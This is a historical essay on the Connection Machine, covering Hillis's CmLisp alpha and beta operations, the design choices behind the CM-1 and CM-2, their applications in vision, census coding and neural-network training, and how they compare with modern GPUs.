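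**Alpha**, written α, means "do this everywhere at once". The expression `(α+ {A→1 B→2} {A→3 B→3})` adds the values with matching indices and gives `{A→4 B→5}`. The result omits any index missing from either xector. A dot marks anything that already has a separate value in each cell, so `α(+ •X 1)` adds 1 to every value in X. One of Steele and Hillis's examples, `α(+ (* •C 9/5) 32)`, converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it would turn `[0 100]` into `[32 212]`. They pointed out that a programmer can read this either as one calculation on a whole list or as an ordinary single-number program that every cell runs on its own data. Code written for one processor may therefore need only a few extra symbols to run on thousands.

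**Beta**, written β, combines many values into one. `(β+ {A→1 B→2 C→3})` gives 6, and the cells add the values in a tree. Given a second xector, beta treats it as a list of destinations and combines any values that arrive at the same place. `(β+ [1 2 5] [X Z Z])` sends 1 to X and both 2 and 5 to Z, which gives `{X→1 Z→7}`. This makes counting easy. `(β+ α1 [A B A C A B])` sends a 1 to each letter's place and gives `{A→3 B→2 C→1}`.

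With these pieces, the shortest-path method takes only a few lines of code. G is the set of points, and each point stores a label and a set of neighbours.

| What it does | CmLisp |
|---|---|
| Sets every label to infinity | `α(SETF (LABEL •G) +INF)` |
| Sets A's label to 0 | `(SETF (LABEL A) 0)` |
| Repeats the next line until B's label is finite | `(LOOP UNTIL (< (LABEL B) +INF) DO` |
| Gives every point but A one more than its neighbours' lowest label | `α(SETF (LABEL •(REMOVE A G)) (1+ (βMIN α(LABEL •(NEIGHBORS •G))))))` |
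| Returns the answer | `(LABEL B)` |

The first two lines look almost the same, but one sets 10,000 labels and the other sets a single label. In the fourth line, the inner alpha collects the labels of a point's neighbours, `βMIN` picks the lowest, and the outer alpha does this for every point at once.

Hillis used CmLisp to define the machine: "Processors are alpha, routers are beta." Alpha has each cell work on its own data, while beta moves data between cells and combines it on arrival. By this definition, a good Connection Machine runs CmLisp quickly and cheaply, whatever its wiring. The definition also leaves open whether the cells share one stream of instructions. Alpha can apply a different operation in each cell, so some cells can add while others subtract. Hardware with a single instruction stream gives the same result, but more slowly.

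The language matches the hardware less closely than the slogan implies. In the path program, the inner alpha reads labels stored in other cells, which requires messages and therefore routers. Beta also needs processors, to add or compare values when they meet. The slogan is more useful as a guide to speed. Arithmetic within a cell is fast and moving data between cells is slow, so a programmer can roughly estimate a program's speed by looking for where values have to move.

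CmLisp hides the distances between cells. But distance is one reason to expect physics-like laws in large computers, because wires have to fit into three-dimensional space and signals take time to cross it. Hillis gives two examples in the dissertation's last chapter. Messages curve around congested regions, somewhat as gravity bends light, and cells that keep swapping places to get closer to their partners cluster as if they attracted one another. He presents these only as similarities of form and does not work out any laws.

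## How the AI aims shaped the CM-1, and how they fared

By 1983 Hillis had a design and some prototype chips at MIT's AI Laboratory, but he could not build the whole machine there. That year he helped found Thinking Machines, with Sheryl Handler as its president. The dates that follow are from Tucker and Robertson's *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine*. With money from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, the company had a prototype of 16,384 processors by the end of 1984. A full CM-1, with 65,536 processors, was running by November 1985. It went on sale in April 1986, and the first machines went to MIT and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer that summer.

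Hillis, in *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine*, a memoir from 1989, recalled telling the physicist over lunch that he planned to start a company to build a computer with a million processors. Feynman called it "positively the dopiest idea I ever heard" and agreed to spend the summer working there. He arrived the day after the founders incorporated the company, when nobody had thought about anything technical for months, and they sent him out to buy office supplies. Then they asked him whether the routers had enough buffers to hold waiting messages. Feynman wrote differential equations for quantities such as the average number of 1s in an address, and concluded that five buffers per chip would do. The engineers' own analysis said seven, so they ignored him until the following spring, when the chip turned out to be slightly too big to manufacture. They cut the buffers to five, and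 the machine worked. (The dissertation, submitted a year after that, still gives the number as seven.)

The company's leaders also wanted the cabinet's appearance to persuade doubters that the machine belonged to a new generation, as Thiel (1993) explained in *Machina Cogitans*. Thiel's group designed a black cube, 1.5 metres high, made of eight smaller cubes, with a red light for each of the 4,096 processor chips. Feynman's son Carl, who had worked on Hillis's thesis project, had imagined the lights flickering like neurons. Tucker and Robertson's article gives the lights a more practical purpose, helping engineers find faults.

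### A processor for short pieces of data

Hillis made the cells one bit wide because he expected them to run programs that manipulate symbols. These programs spend much of their time on small items, such as true-or-false values, characters and codes for types of object. A computer with 32-bit words has to pack these items into words and unpack them, and most of its arithmetic unit does nothing useful while it works on a single true-or-false value.

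At each step, a CM-1 cell reads two bits from its memory and one from a flag, which is a one-bit store inside the processor. It produces two new bits, one for memory and one for a flag. The instruction includes a table for each output, listing the result for all eight possible inputs, so a single kind of step can perform any logical operation on three bits. To add 3 and 6, the cell starts from the right-hand bits and keeps the carry in a flag:

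| Step | Bit of 3 | Bit of 6 | Carry in | Bit stored | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the stored bits are 1001, or 9.

Hillis acknowledged that having 32 times as many small processors might gain nothing, because adding two 32-bit numbers this way takes 32 cycles, while a processor with a 32-bit arithmetic unit needs only one. He answered that small processors might be disproportionately cheap, and that their cycles might be faster because a carry has to travel across only one bit at a time. But he added that the speed advantage disappears if memory limits the cycle time, as it seems to have done in the CM-1. Each step took three ticks of a four-megahertz clock, one for each memory access.

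A 32-bit addition on the CM-1 took about 24 microseconds. Hillis put the machine's peak at about 1,000 million such additions a second, and Tucker and Robertson later gave 2,000 million. They also reported that the CM-2, which kept the one-bit design, performed 2,500 million 32-bit operations a second, or 4,000 million 8-bit ones. Cutting the data to a quarter of the length therefore saved little more than a third of the time, rather than the three quarters that the number of bits would suggest. Steps that take the same time whatever the data length, such as decoding instructions, presumably took up much of the remaining time.

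For a similar reason, Hillis left out hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers in a form like scientific notation. Symbolic programs rarely use such numbers, and anything added to one cell has to be added to all 65,536. He based the programming language on Lisp partly because AI researchers already knew it, though he thought most of the new language's ideas would work equally well in C or Fortran.

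The CM-1 had a general communications network because links between pieces of knowledge follow no regular pattern. The network was expensive and slow. On the CM-2, sending 32 bits to arbitrary cells typically took 600 microseconds, compared with 96 for sending them to neighbours on a grid. One round of general messages took as long as about 23 additions, so a program that followed links through a semantic network would have spent most of its time waiting for messages.

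### One program for every cell

The machine Hillis first imagined, with a separate program in every cell, was MIMD (multiple instruction, multiple data). The CM-1 was SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), with one stream of instructions for all the cells. Each cell could carry out or skip an instruction depending on a flag.

The cells shared one set of control circuits because of the size of their instructions. Each instruction was 96 bits long, though many only combined a few bits, and a cell's entire memory could hold only 42 of them. If a million cells had each fetched their own instructions through the network, it would have had to carry 96 million bits of instructions on every cycle. Shorter, more powerful instructions would have needed a more complicated processor in every cell. Sharing the control circuits left more of the hardware free to work on data.

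Hillis thought the difference between SIMD and MIMD "less profound" than it appeared, since either kind of machine can imitate the other with a loss of speed that does not grow with the size of the problem. That loss can still be large, because cells in a SIMD machine that need different routines have to take turns. If there are 50 routines of ten steps each, every cell sits idle for 490 of the 500 steps. Hillis wrote that SIMD was better where control was regular, and that MIMD might do better where control was complex and depended on the data. He also wrote that symbolic programs spend a large share of their time on control operations. By his own account, then, SIMD suited scientific simulation better than the AI programs he had in mind. It was probably still the right choice in 1983, because a MIMD machine with this many cells might never have been built.

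### Too little memory for a mind

For large problems, the CM-1 could supply as many processors as Hillis required only by having each cell do the work of several, which split the cell's memory among them.

Hillis estimated that a cell needs 288 bits of memory: 128 for three addresses and a code for the type of object, at 32 bits each, 128 for four temporary values, and 32 for flags. The CM-1 had 4,096 bits per cell, about 14 times as much. But the 10,000-point graph in his dissertation needs 990,000 cells, so each real cell has to stand in for about 16 virtual ones and run each instruction 16 times. Each virtual cell then gets only 256 bits, 32 fewer than it needs. The graph barely fits if addresses are cut from 32 bits to 20, which is enough to number a million cells and saves 36 bits per virtual cell.

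A semantic network with the same number of links needs about twice as many cells, which leaves 128 bits for each. By Hillis's figure, the addresses and type code alone take all 128. Shorter addresses would free about 33 bits, enough for one temporary value, but he wanted four. He also expected real networks to have millions of links, several times more than this one, so the CM-1 was too small for the job that had inspired it.

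### Recognising shapes, coding the census, learning to read aloud

Tucker and Robertson list applications in nine fields, including computer vision, document retrieval and machine learning. They do not list commonsense reasoning over a semantic network, which Hillis had called one of the primary motivations for the design. The omission is striking, but the list is only partial, so it does not prove that nobody tried.

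One of the vision programs came closest to what Hillis had asked for. It recognised flat, rigid objects and assigned a separate processor to each feature of each known object. The program first found edges in the image, fitted straight lines to them and noted the corners where lines met. It then compared every corner in the image with every stored corner at once. A match suggested which object might be there, and its position and angle. The program checked the image for the other features each guess predicted, and kept the guesses with the most support. A hidden feature weakened a guess but did not rule it out.

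The whole process took about six seconds on 65,536 processors, whether the program stored ten objects or a hundred. Adding objects did not slow the program, which is good evidence for Hillis's central idea. The result can hold only while there are enough processors for all the stored features, though, and recognising a hundred flat shapes is much easier than recognising Picasso's horses. Tucker and Robertson wrote that recognising objects in natural scenes was still an unsolved problem.

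Other researchers at the company used examples instead of rules. In memory-based reasoning, which Craig Stanfill and David Waltz introduced in 1986, a program compares a new case with every case in its memory and copies the answer from the closest matches. Creecy and Masand (1992) used it to sort written answers from the US census into 232 categories of industry and 504 of occupation. Their program searched 132,247 answers that clerks had already classified.

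Some words are much better clues than others, so the program weights each word by how strongly it points to particular categories:

weight of a word = sum over all categories of (probability of the category, given the word)²

If there are ten categories and a word is equally common in all of them, its weight is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. A word divided evenly between two categories gets 0.5, and a word found in only one gets 1. Pairs of words can predict the category better than single words. When the description of the industry included "shop", the category was general machinery 24 percent of the time, and when the occupation was "machinist", it was general machinery 29 percent of the time. When both words appeared, the figure was 93 percent.

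The program could handle 60 percent of the answers about as accurately as human clerks, compared with 47 percent for an expert system (a program built from specialists' rules) that the Census Bureau had developed. Creecy and Masand reported that their program took four person-months to build and the expert system took 192. Neither figure includes classifying the examples, which both projects needed, and the memory-based program used far more computing power. Even so, the result is impressive, and the machine achieved it without a network of concepts. The stored examples are not linked to one another; each processor compares its own with the new case, and the machine then combines the results.

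Neural networks made just as little use of symbols. Blelloch and Rosenberg's *Network learning on the connection machine* (1987) describes the first version of back-propagation for a fine-grained parallel computer. Back-propagation trains a network by working backwards from its errors and adjusting the strength of each connection to reduce them. Their example was NETtalk, which learns to pronounce English text. The Connection Machine could simulate networks with up to 16 million links, at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2, a leading supercomputer of the time.

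Zhang, McKenna and colleagues (1989), in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, reached 180 million connections a second when running a neural network and 40 million weight updates a second when training one, mainly by passing messages between neighbouring processors on a grid. The network's layers were regular enough that the program made little use of the general router, the part of the machine that had cost the most.

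Witbrock and Zagha (1989) trained NETtalk on the GF11, an experimental IBM computer, at 900 million connections a second, using only 356 processors. Each processor was far more powerful than a CM-2 cell, and good at arithmetic. The GF11 was more than twenty times as fast as the CM-2, though this ratio is only a rough guide because the two groups used different programs and measured speed in slightly different ways. The comparison still suggests that learning needed fast arithmetic more than it needed tens of thousands of processors.

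Waltz, who led much of this work at Thinking Machines, had already moved away from the idea of intelligence as reasoning over symbols. In his 1987 paper *Connectionist Models*, he called systems based on logic and exact matching "inevitably brittle" because they fail completely on cases slightly outside their rules. He doubted that neural networks could replace them entirely. He argued that a large network with random connections would have too much to learn, so engineers would have to build in a good deal of structure, as evolution has done for people. He also expected suitable hardware to be the easiest part of building a system that understood language.

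### Floating point and the turn to science

Scientists began to influence the machine before it was built. Hillis had assumed that it would be poor at heavy numerical work, and in the summer of 1983 Feynman tested this on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the particles that make up protons. The calculation divides space and time into a four-dimensional lattice and multiplies matrices throughout it, all of which can be done at once. Feynman knew only one programming language well, Basic, so he invented a parallel version of it, wrote the program and worked through it by hand to estimate its speed. He concluded that the Connection Machine would be faster than a computer Caltech was building specially for the problem, and told Hillis that his machine could "actually do something *useful*."

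Stephen Wolfram, another physicist who consulted for the company, then used the machine to simulate a turbulent fluid as imaginary particles, each moving in one of six directions. Hillis recalled that the film of the simulation excited everyone at the company and that they began planning to add floating-point hardware.

The CM-2 went on sale in April 1987. Each cell had 65,536 bits of memory, 16 times as much as in the CM-1, and the whole machine would have had enough for a semantic network with two million links. It also had better input and output, and a disk system that held at least five gigabytes. Buyers could add a floating-point unit for every 32 cells, which made floating-point calculations more than 20 times faster. Because the cells handled numbers one bit at a time, a second chip had to rearrange the bits into whole words before the floating-point unit could use them. For numerical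 work, a full CM-2 was in effect a computer with 2,048 large processors, and the tiny cells served mainly as its memory and wiring.

Scientific problems suited this machine well. Tucker and Robertson reported simulations of up to a million molecules at more than 2.6 billion floating-point operations a second. Every molecule obeys the same laws, so a shared stream of instructions wastes little time, and in a solid each molecule interacts mostly with its neighbours, so a program can use the fast grid. Scientists also had problems they could already state but could not solve on other computers. AI researchers were in a weaker position. Waltz wrote of language-understanding programs that, even if someone could build them, "we don't know quite what we'd do with such systems".

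Thinking Machines later gave up the one-bit cell. Its CM-5, introduced in 1991, consisted of racks of microprocessors joined by a fast network. The company failed a few years later, which Hillis blamed largely on his own business mistakes.

### What present AI runs on

AI models now routinely describe pictures, and they can write a sentence about *The Watering Place* in seconds. They run on graphics processors and similar chips, in which thousands of small arithmetic units carry out the same instructions on different numbers. In Thiel's 2016 interview, Hillis called graphics processors "basically little Connection Machines". He was right about how they are controlled, and he was right in 1985 that describing a picture would take enormous parallel computing power. Waltz's guess that hardware would be the easy part looks worse, since slow computers held back the learning methods of the 1980s.

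Hillis added in the interview that graphics processors have less of "the connection part", which is a bigger difference than he made it sound. A model that describes pictures turns the image into lists of numbers and repeatedly multiplies them by large tables of learned weights. It does not match shapes against a library and then look up facts about horses. Its knowledge does lie in its connections, as Hillis and Minsky expected, but those connections are numbers in a table. In the simplest kind of layer, every unit connects to every unit in the next. The pattern is the same whatever the model has learned, so nobody has to rewire the machine to fit the knowledge. Graphics processors are built around the dense floating-point arithmetic that Hillis left out of the CM-1. They often use numbers of eight bits or fewer, so he had a point about the waste in wide arithmetic units, though he was thinking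 of symbols.

Designers also haven't merged memory with processing as Hillis proposed. A model's weights mostly sit in separate memory chips, and when a language model produces text one word at a time, fetching them often takes longer than the arithmetic. Large models also run on many chips, which need fast networks to exchange results. But this traffic is mostly large blocks of numbers moving in patterns engineers can plan in advance, whereas Hillis built his router for millions of small messages to unpredictable addresses.

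Semantic networks eventually found a large-scale use. Hillis returned to them at a later company, Metaweb, which Google bought, and its work became part of the store of facts behind Google's search engine. In 2016 he still regarded this kind of symbolic knowledge as separate from what neural networks did, though he thought they might come to encode it too. Neural networks now do encode such knowledge. A language model can answer whether a dropped apple will fall, a question Hillis expected to take a conventional computer hours, without anyone having entered a link between apples and falling.
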